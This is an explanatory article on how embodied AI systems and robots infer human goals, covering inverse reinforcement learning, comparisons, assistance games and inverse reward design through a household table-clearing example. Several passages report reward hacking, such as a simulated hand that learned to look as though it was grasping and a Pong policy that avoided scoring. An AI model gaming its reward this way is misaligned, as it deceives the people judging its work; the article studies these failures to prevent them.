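# How AI agents that act in the physical world learn what people want

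## What it takes to give a robot a goal

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robotic arm, a wheeled cart or a humanoid. It needs a goal, a standard for judging whether one way of moving is better than another, and that goal has to come from people. People are poor at writing it down. They can show a robot what to do, stop it when it goes wrong, pick the better of two attempts or give it an order, but none of these conveys everything they care about. Researchers study how to turn this partial evidence into behaviour that people would accept, mostly under the names "reward learning" and "value alignment".

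Someone might tell a household robot to clear the table after dinner and then leave the room. On the table are plates, cutlery, a half-full glass of wine and, among the plates, a child's half-finished drawing. An open laptop sits between the glass and the kitchen door, and the child is asleep in the next room. The instruction mentioned none of this, and hardly anyone would think to include it. An adult guest would know to carry the wine around the laptop, leave the drawing alone and stack the plates quietly. The robot has to get that knowledge from something other than the instruction.

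### The reinforcement learning loop

Much of the vocabulary for robot goals comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by scoring what it does. At each moment the robot receives an observation, which consists of camera images, the angles of its joints, and perhaps the pressure on its fingers. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The action changes the world a little, a reward function gives a numerical score to the state or action, and the robot receives its next observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total score over a whole attempt.

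The reward for delivering the glass arrives only when it reaches the kitchen, after hundreds of small movements, and it isn't obvious which of them deserve the credit. Many methods therefore also train a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given situation s:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the value function predicted. Training makes an action more likely in that situation if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

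This can go wrong at the dinner table, as an example with invented numbers shows. An engineer writes a reward of 1 point for every item that reaches the kitchen, minus 0.01 points per second. The robot is holding the glass of wine. Its usual route, round the far side of the table, takes ten seconds, so the value function predicts 0.90 (ignoring γ). During training, the arm happens to swing straight over the laptop, and the robot reaches the kitchen in six seconds and scores 0.94. The advantage is +0.04, so training pushes the policy towards the shorter route. If one crossing in 200 spills wine on the keyboard, that attempt still scores 0.94, because the reward counts the glass even when it arrives empty.

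The engineer can add a penalty, L, for wine on the laptop. The short route is then worth 0.94 − L/200 on average. If the long route still wets the laptop one time in 10,000, it is worth 0.90 − L/10,000. The long route is better once L is above roughly 8. Above 9,000, the best policy is to leave the glass on the table, because even the long route's expected penalty exceeds its expected reward. Almost any penalty between those two figures would work, so choosing L is fairly easy in this case.

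The hard part is thinking of the laptop, and then of everything else that matters. The reward as written gives a full point for carrying off the child's drawing and has no penalty for noise. Next week there could be a passport or a lit candle on the table. Some of these concerns also conflict. For example, how many extra minutes of work the child's sleep is worth depends on the family and the evening. Anything missing from a reward function has a weight of zero, and a well-trained policy will sacrifice it to save four seconds. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores high on the reward as written or learned but fails at what people wanted.

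### What people supply instead

If nobody can write the whole reward, the robot must work from evidence that people can give.

Demonstrations, the richest kind, are recordings of a person doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. A two-minute recording at ten readings a second yields 1,200 pairs of observation and action, but it doesn't show why the demonstrator chose those actions. A demonstrator who takes the wine the long way round may have been protecting the laptop or avoiding a chair, and the two explanations lead to different behaviour if someone moves the chair.

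A comparison is a person's judgement that one recorded attempt is better than another. Making one is easier than steering a robot arm through the task, and people who can't do the steering can often still tell a good attempt from a bad one. But the answer to an either-or question carries at most one bit of information, so a robot needs many comparisons.

A person can correct a robot while it is acting by grabbing its arm, taking over the controls or calling out "not over the laptop". Corrections come when the policy is going wrong, so each one is very useful. But they require someone who is watching and can react before the glass tips, and in the example that person has left the room.

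Success labels take even less effort, because someone only has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure afterwards. The label covers only what the labeller checked, so an attempt that cleared the table but woke the child may well be marked a success.

Instructions can express things that are awkward to demonstrate. "Never throw away anything my daughter has drawn" covers drawings that don't exist yet, and no set of recordings does that as concisely. But the listener has to fill in what an instruction leaves out, which is what caused the trouble with "clear the table".

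### What a body changes

Chatbots and coding agents also get their goals from people by these routes, but getting a goal wrong is more serious when the agent acts physically. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the potential for harm in physical settings as "direct and immediate", giving the example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. A person can delete a bad paragraph but can't undo spilling wine into a keyboard or, worse, scalding someone.

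This is a problem for learning by trial and error. In the worked example, the policy can discover the penalty only by incurring it, which takes an average of 200 crossings and ruins a laptop each time. The crossings are also slow. If clearing a table takes five minutes, a hundred attempts take more than eight hours, and somebody has to lay the table again each time. Simulation speeds up the physics, but it can't show how this family feels about the drawing.

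Even a robot with a good policy makes many mistakes if it moves all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. They note that a mistake could be expensive in a factory but could kill someone in a hospital.

Some people affected by the robot never gave it any evidence of what they want. The sleeping child, visitors and neighbours recorded no demonstrations and labelled no attempts, so the robot learns about their interests only if the owner, the manufacturer or the training data happened to include them.

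### How a robot of 2026 divides the work

Most of the more versatile robots are now built on large models trained on images and text. A vision-language model takes in both and answers in text. Yuan, Huang and colleagues describe the usual design in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, in which an encoder turns the image into features, an adapter converts those into a form a language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends this design to movement. Given camera images and a phrase such as "pick up the wine glass", it outputs motor commands.

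A common arrangement uses one model of each kind. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the version that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released in July. The vision-language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), talks to people, observes the room, plans the steps, sends them to the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. If a step fails, the system can try again. Tasks run for several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one demonstration, a humanoid was given a conversational request to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the bin and put it in. A lighter VLA that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

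The reasoning model can control a robot without a VLA. In a demonstration from Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model calls the built-in navigation and arm controls of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

At the dinner table, the reasoning model would look at the scene and break "clear the table" into shorter orders, such as "take the wine glass to the kitchen counter". The VLA would turn each order into motion. Either model could protect the laptop. The reasoning model might add "keep away from the laptop" to the order. If it doesn't, the route depends on the habits the VLA learned in training, which may or may not include steering liquids away from electronics. Leaving the drawing alone depends almost entirely on the reasoning model, which must never order the VLA to move it.

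Humanoid robots are reaching places full of bystanders before they reach many homes. They are still far fewer than the older robots used in industry, but their numbers are growing fast. Factories worldwide had five million of the older kind in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of those repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars, and get their goal from an engineer who fixes their movements in advance. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. Over 60% of them went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub reported on 5 December that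 Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, with theme parks, shops and public venues behind most of the latest growth.

Shipments are a weak guide to competence. A humanoid that dances at a theme park has a narrow job, so the problem of giving it a goal hardly arises. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, robots running Gemini Robotics 2 are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. The laboratory has since released a stronger VLA, which Parada (2026) presented on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at the laboratory, who expects robots in daily life in five to ten years but would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime" three years ago.

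### Where the goal could be held

The main schools of thought on robot goals disagree about where the person's goal should be held. If the wine had just gone into the keyboard, for example, each school would have the engineers repair something different.

- They might repair an inferred reward function. On this view the robot works back from demonstrations or comparisons to the reward that would explain them, and then acts to maximise it. The spill means that the inferred reward put too little weight on the laptop.
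- The goal might be held in a belief that stays uncertain. The robot keeps many candidate reward functions in play and lets its doubt affect what it does, for instance by asking about the laptop before it lifts the glass. A spill suggests that it ruled out the right candidate too early, or never had it.
- It might have no separate existence outside the policy. Demonstrations, corrections and success labels shape the network directly, and care around laptops is a habit of movement. The repair is more training data.
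- A vision-language model's judgement might hold it. The model watches recorded attempts and scores them, drawing on what it absorbed about wine and computers from pictures and text. If it gave full marks to swings over the keyboard, the judge needs fixing.
- Written instructions might hold it, with a model to interpret them afresh in each new situation. Someone adds a sentence about electronics, or finds out why the model misread the sentence that was already there.
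- Or it might sit in the cost that a planner tries to minimise. A world model, a trained network that predicts what will happen after a given action, forecasts the result of many possible movements, and the planner picks the cheapest. Either the forecast missed the spill or the cost ignored it.

Real systems combine these methods. Google DeepMind's two-part robot uses at least three. Its VLA learned movements from examples, and its reasoning model takes instructions in words and judges from video whether a step succeeded. Counterpoint Research describes an emerging industry pattern of merging world models with VLAs, which adds prediction. In a robot like that, the wine may have ended up in the keyboard because an instruction left out the laptop, because the arm had learned a bad habit, or because a success check covered only where the glass ended up, and fixing one of these problems would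 not fix the other two.

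## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) presented methods for doing this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted the reward function, not just a copy of the demonstrator's movements, because they considered it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this phrase.

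Suppose a person carrying wine to the kitchen swings wide to the left of a laptop. A robot that copies the movement will still swing left after someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, where the detour no longer protects it. A robot that has learned a 10-point penalty for holding liquid above a laptop can plan a new route wherever the laptop is. The penalty is compact because it is a single number, and an engineer can inspect it and correct a 0.1 that should be a 10 before the robot spills anything. However, the robot has to recognise laptops, and it needs a planner or another round of reinforcement learning to turn the reward into movement.

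### From one expert to a range of possible goals

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who acts optimally and looked for the reward functions that would make this behaviour optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is as good as any other. To choose among them they picked the reward function R that maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ × (total size of R)

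Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot will receive if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as the expert does. The bracket favours reward functions under which the expert's choices earn clearly more than the alternatives. The λ term favours simple reward functions that are zero in most situations.

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that an engineer has listed in advance:

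R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

In the wine example, φ₁ might be time taken, φ₂ time spent above electronics and φ₃ noise. They sought a policy with the same expected total of each feature as the demonstrator. The reward depends only on these totals, so two policies with equal totals earn equal reward whatever the weights are. The robot can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without finding the true weights. This guarantee covers only the listed features. A robot with no feature for children's drawings could match every total and still throw one away.

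Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up looking for a single answer. Their method starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over reward functions. This requires a model of how likely the person is to take each action if a given reward function describes their goal. One such model makes an action more probable the higher its Q value, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterward. Because worse actions still have some probability, a demonstrator can make mistakes without ruling out the true goal.

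A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching feature totals and dealt with a gap in it. Many mixtures of behaviour have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing between them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and otherwise has the greatest entropy, which means that it commits itself to nothing the data don't require. The result is

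P(path) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the path's feature totals. Learning then amounts to nudging each weight up if demonstrators show more of that feature than the model predicts, and down if they show less.

Scoring whole paths gives different probabilities from scoring one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead across town and two of them share their first street. A model that scores each turn separately gives those two a probability of 25% each and gives 50% to the route that starts on a different street. The maximum-entropy model scores whole routes, so it gives each one a probability of one third.

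The researchers tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They learned one set of weights for these counts from a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.7% for the best competing learning method and 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

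The lead of one percentage point over the rival is small, but the experiment is better evidence for the three adjectives Ng and Russell applied to reward functions. One short list of weights served for every destination in the city, and the researchers could interpret the weights by converting them into seconds. For instance, drivers treated each extra road segment as if it added 1.4 seconds to the trip. But the researchers chose the features, so the weights could not capture a driver's habit of avoiding a particular school when classes let out.

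Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that chance events have little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, drops this assumption by letting each action depend only on what the demonstrator has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

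### The noisy-choice model

The exponential in these formulas has a justification that doesn't depend on paths or robots. Suppose a person chooses among options c with rewards r(c), and the robot knows only roughly how good the person is at choosing, in the form of the average reward of their choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the choice probabilities from the maximum-entropy principle. Among all the probabilities that fit the average, take those that maximise

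−Σ P(c) log P(c)

subject to Σ P(c) = 1 and Σ P(c) r(c) = the known average. Each constraint brings in a multiplier, β for the average and μ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero gives

−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) − μ = 0

so log P(c) is β r(c) plus a constant, and therefore

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. This is the noisy-choice model. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7.

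In a small example, the robot can carry the wine along path A, which crosses over the laptop and takes 5 seconds, or path B, which goes around it and takes 8. Each second loses the robot 1 point. The robot doesn't know whether this family minds wine being carried over a laptop, so it assigns equal probability to penalties of 0 and 10 points for doing so. It assumes β is 1. Then it sees the owner take path B.

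| If the penalty is | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability that the owner takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −8 | 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047 |
| 10 | −15 | −8 | 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.999 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the penalty rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.999) / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.955

One demonstration is strong evidence that the owner cares about the laptop, because an owner who didn't care would hardly ever waste three seconds. A second one would raise the probability to about 0.998. The change also affects routes the owner never showed. Before the demonstration, the expected penalty was 5 points, so a robot maximising expected reward would have accepted a detour of up to 5 seconds to avoid a laptop. Now it would accept a detour of up to about 9.5 seconds, on this table or another.

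The answer depends heavily on β. If the robot assumes the owner is careless and sets β to 0.1, the same demonstration moves the probability only to 0.61. The answer also depends on the candidates. The robot considered only two, so it would have reached the same 0.955 if the owner had been avoiding a chair.

When there are just two options, the formula simplifies to

P(option 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(1) − r(2)]))

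The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, estimates scores from paired comparisons. For a robot, the scores are the rewards of its recorded attempts, and the estimated chance that a person prefers one attempt to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' Elo scores giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

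### One model for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues argue that the same formula covers much more than demonstrations and comparisons. To use a piece of behaviour as evidence, the robot needs a set of options that the person could have chosen from, and a way of translating each option into robot movement, because only movements have rewards. At the dinner table it would work like this:

| What the person does | What they could have done | What probably has the higher reward |
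|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the way round the laptop | Demonstrated any other route | The route shown, over all others |
| Picks the first of two video clips | Picked the second | The first clip's movement, over the second's |
| Pushes the arm away from the laptop | Pushed it in another direction or by another amount | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position, over other bends |
| Says "not over the laptop" | Given another instruction | Routes that fit these words, over routes that fit the alternatives |
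| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping where it is, over carrying on |

Switching the robot off can be as informative as choosing between paths A and B. Suppose the robot is heading for the laptop, and the owner would consider a half-finished job 3 points worse than a harmless crossing. If there is no penalty for crossing the laptop, switching off is 3 points worse than letting the robot continue. If the penalty is 10, switching off is 7 points better. These are the same differences as between paths A and B, so pressing the button also raises the probability of the penalty to 0.955. A robot that stopped without updating its estimate would lose this information and might head over the laptop again the next day.

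Treating an instruction as a choice among things the speaker could have said helps a robot avoid reading it too literally. A robot that never moves obeys "not over the laptop", but an owner who wanted it to stay still would have told it to. The state of a room before the robot acts can also be evidence of what people want. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to the door and has no footprints on it, the people who live there have probably been walking round it.

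If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed, the robot multiplies their probabilities together, so a demonstration on Monday and a shove on Thursday both update the same belief about the reward. The weak point is that the robot usually has to guess which options the person had. For example, it may assume that an owner who took the long way could have taken the short one, when a guest was blocking it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

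### Training simulated robots on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that comparisons alone can train complicated behaviour, even in a body nothing like a person's. One of their examples of a task whose reward nobody knows how to write is cleaning a table. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the score that a reward model gives it.
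2. Software picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one, calls a tie or declines to judge.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of its moments, and training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people slip even when one clip is obviously better.

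On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, which the learner never saw. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took an hour or less. With 900 comparisons, the researchers also trained a one-legged hopping robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward existed. The results with human judges came from one run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the judgements for two of the eight tasks.

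When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model missed. In the video game *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people mark down such behaviour as it appears, provided that they can see what is wrong with it. A simulated hand trained on comparisons, for example, learned to look as though it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

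### Asking better questions

A robot that learns from comparisons should avoid asking people for ones that teach it little. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

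Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, choose the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = (the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the rewards they might have)

Both are entropies, measured in bits. In the laptop example, the robot can hardly guess whether the owner would prefer path A or path B, so its uncertainty is close to 1 bit. The owner would be fairly sure of their preference whichever penalty is the true one, so their average uncertainty is only about 0.14 bits. The robot would therefore learn about 0.86 bits from the answer on average. If the robot instead shows two routes that both go round the laptop in 8 seconds, the robot and the owner each have a full bit of uncertainty, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

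An earlier method, volume removal, looks for questions whose answers the robot finds hardest to predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking someone to compare a movement with itself gets the highest possible score under that method. In their studies, people found questions chosen for information gain easier to answer, both in two simulations (15 participants) and on a real Fetch robot (12 participants). With information gain, the robot can also stop asking when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the effort of answering it.

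Learning from comparisons is still slow at first, because the robot has to narrow down all possible rewards one bit at a time. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to speed up this search. In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. For the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for that task.

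Bıyık and colleagues proved that demonstrations should come before comparisons if the noisy-choice model holds. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen one can choose better questions. Jeon and colleagues also found in simulations that demonstrations were most informative at the beginning and comparisons were most informative later.

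Palan's team also tested the combined method with 15 people, who taught a Fetch arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant used both Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations, and the combined method, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the combined method did the task better, and more of them would choose it again. They didn't find it easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

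In several cases, the robot that learned only from demonstrations had learned too large a penalty for going near the block. This did no harm in the training layout. But in a test layout with the block closer to the arm, the penalty outweighed the reward for reaching the target, and the robot didn't try to reach it. So a reward function carries over to new situations, but errors in its weights carry over too, and they may go unnoticed until the layout changes.

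### Letting people name what they are judging

Most of these methods have people say which attempt is better overall. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that this can be hard to answer sensibly. For example, a robot putting toast on a plate might grab the toast with its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other. People will disagree about which is better, and a single answer doesn't show the reason for it.

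In a method published in June, an annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and marks the better one, or calls them equal, on each of several axes, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. A single reward model, built on a vision-language model with about four billion parameters, takes the camera images and the name of an axis and outputs a score. Training applies the Bradley-Terry model to one axis at a time. Because the axes are named in ordinary words, the model can use what it learned about "fast" when somebody else writes "speed".

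The policy is a VLA that the researchers train to reproduce all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its instruction. It learns what a toast delivery with a hygiene score of −2 looks like as well as one with +2. When the robot is in use, the operator writes high scores into the instruction. The team can then record new attempts, collect new judgements and train again. This method avoids the trial-and-error training that Christiano and colleagues used, which needs too many attempts for a real robot.

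Torne and colleagues tested it on a Franka arm with two cameras, running each method 20 times per task. The success rates were:

| Task | Freeform axes | One overall preference, with a similar number of judgements | Imitation plus successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
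| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points compares an average of 75% with 37% for the next-best method, which learns from success labels. Extra labelling doesn't explain the gain, since the overall-preference version had a comparable number of judgements on most tasks. Freeform judgements were about 1.85 times faster to collect per judgement, because an annotator gives several after watching one pair of videos.

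Some of the gain comes from the choice of tasks. The cube task measures whether an operator can direct the robot to one of three bowls. The other methods couldn't take that direction, so they did about as well as chance or worse. Without the cube task, the lead is still large, at 33 points. In a simulated task of sorting two objects into boxes, the method scored 84% and the overall-preference version 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The axes were also less freeform than the name suggests. The researchers fixed them in advance for three of the four real tasks, and annotators wrote their own only for the toast task. Their 41 labels were mostly variations on a few themes, such as cleanliness, speed and plating quality.

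Separate axes let the policy combine behaviors it has never seen together. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on a left-hand peg but only slowly on a right-hand one. When asked for both speed and the right-hand peg, the freeform policy took about two-thirds as long as the overall-preference version.

They also restore some of the ability to inspect reward functions that was lost when those functions became neural networks. An engineer still can't read four billion parameters the way Ziebart's team could read the weight on a left turn. But when the arm was setting the table, the scores for the plates and the cup changed at about the moment it put each one down, so an engineer could check them against the video. The model trained on overall preferences gave a large burst of reward near the end, when the robot had not just finished any particular step.

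A family could have such a robot clear the table slowly and quietly while the child sleeps, and quickly on other nights, without retraining it. Someone would have to choose quietness as an axis before training, and the recordings would have to include both noisy and quiet attempts. The policy accepts only the axes it was trained on, so an owner who types in "care with drawings" later can't expect it to have any effect.

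## Keeping the robot uncertain about what the person wants

After one demonstration, the robot in the laptop example put the probability that the family minds wine above the laptop at 0.955. If it treats this as certain, it will choose the right route on most evenings. But it will never ask about the 4.5% chance that they don't mind, and it will have no reason to look for signs that it misread them. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and others who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley, think a robot should never treat its estimate of the reward as final. They see learning what the person wants as part of the task.

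In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell rejects what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it, because people can seldom specify an objective completely. He proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

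### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game for two players, a person and a robot. Most researchers now call it an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states s, such as the positions of the robot, the glass and the laptop
- two sets of actions, one for the person (a_H) and one for the robot (a_R)
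- a rule giving the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for whatever may differ between one person's wishes and another's
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Only the person knows θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The robot holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions.

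In the game, the robot shares the person's reward function without acquiring the person's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that could infer from someone's mornings that they want coffee. The robot shouldn't learn to want coffee for itself, so the game rewards it when the person gets coffee.

The reward function doesn't directly reward teaching or learning. The players do both because it raises their joint score, and this can change how a sensible person behaves. In one of the researchers' examples, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, for 1.02 points, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person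 instead makes one of each, for 1.00 point, the robot infers that they hardly care and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 points on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators do the task as efficiently as they can, so it doesn't account for demonstrations designed to teach. In simulated navigation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots did better after these demonstrations than after efficient ones. The demonstrators were simulated too, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real people teach this way.

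### When a question is worth its cost

The laptop example had a 5-second path over the laptop, an 8-second path around it and a penalty of either 0 or 10. Suppose the robot can also ask the owner, who answers truthfully, and that it loses 1 point for interrupting. The robot then takes whichever path is better given the owner's answer.

| Option | If the penalty is 0 | If it is 10 | At even odds | After the demonstration |
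|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | −5 | −15 | −10 | about −14.5 |
| Long path | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Ask first | −6 | −9 | −7.5 | about −8.9 |

The robot asks when the penalty is as likely as not. After it has seen the owner go around the laptop, it can predict the answer well enough that asking isn't worth losing a point, so it just takes the long path. In general, if p is the probability of the penalty, asking has an expected score of −6 − 3p and the short path has an expected score of −5 − 10p. Asking is the best option when p is between 1/7 and 2/3.

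A robot that replaced its belief with the average penalty, 5 points, would rank the two paths in the same order. But it would value the question at −9 because it would treat the answer as already known, so it would never ask. Russell makes the general point that uncertainty about the goal changes a robot's decisions only if more evidence can still arrive. If none can, the robot may as well act on the average.

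The robot can also get evidence by watching. Suppose the owner is about to carry their own glass to the kitchen. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, seeing which way they go is almost as useful as an answer, and the robot can expect about −6.6 points before counting the delay. Waiting is therefore better than asking if the owner shows their route within about 0.9 seconds, and better than taking the long path immediately if they show it within about 1.4 seconds.

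A robot can also create situations in which the person's behavior reveals their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes a planner that simulates many sequences of actions by the robot and the person. It picks robot actions that make progress on the task and lead towards situations where the person's next move will distinguish between their possible goals. At the dinner table, the robot might hand the owner a glass at the spot where the two routes part.

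*Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (Saborío, Vinci et al., 2025) models a robot's planning as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Here, the hidden part is the person's intention. The planner also allows for sensors that misread what the person is doing. The team reported promising results on a physical robot.

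All of these methods depend on which goals the robot considers possible. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a 2026 paper on robot arms that a person and a computer steer together, describes the first challenge as finding a set of candidate goals that includes the right one, because the robot reasons only about goals in that set. In the laptop example, the only unknown is the size of one penalty, so the robot could keep asking about it and never learn that the family wants to keep the drawing.

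### A written reward as evidence

Engineers will go on writing reward functions, and an uncertain robot can learn from those too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably checked that it led to good behaviour in certain training environments, so the robot should trust it only where those environments would have exposed a mistake. Formally,

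P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward earned, on average, by following the written one in training)

This is the noisy-choice model again, with possible written rewards as the options.

Suppose an engineer tested the table-clearing robot in a kitchen without a laptop and wrote a reward that doesn't mention laptops. A reward with a 10-point laptop penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot learns nothing from the omission, and its probability that there should be a penalty stays at 0.5. If a laptop had been sitting between the table and the door, leaving out a real penalty would have lost the engineer 7 points in testing. With β = 1, the robot would then lower the probability of a penalty from 0.5 to about 0.001.

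Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the uncertain robot sample reward functions from its belief and choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The long path has a reward of −8. With a 10% chance of the penalty, the short path has an expected reward of −6, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses the laptop. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because the short path's reward could be −15.

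They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where the designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. Robots using inverse reward design drove onto lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Inverse reward design had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to infer a matching reward and to judge how uncertain to be about it. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. A household robot that took its reward literally would have the same problem with the child's drawing if its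 vision system labelled every loose sheet of paper as a napkin.

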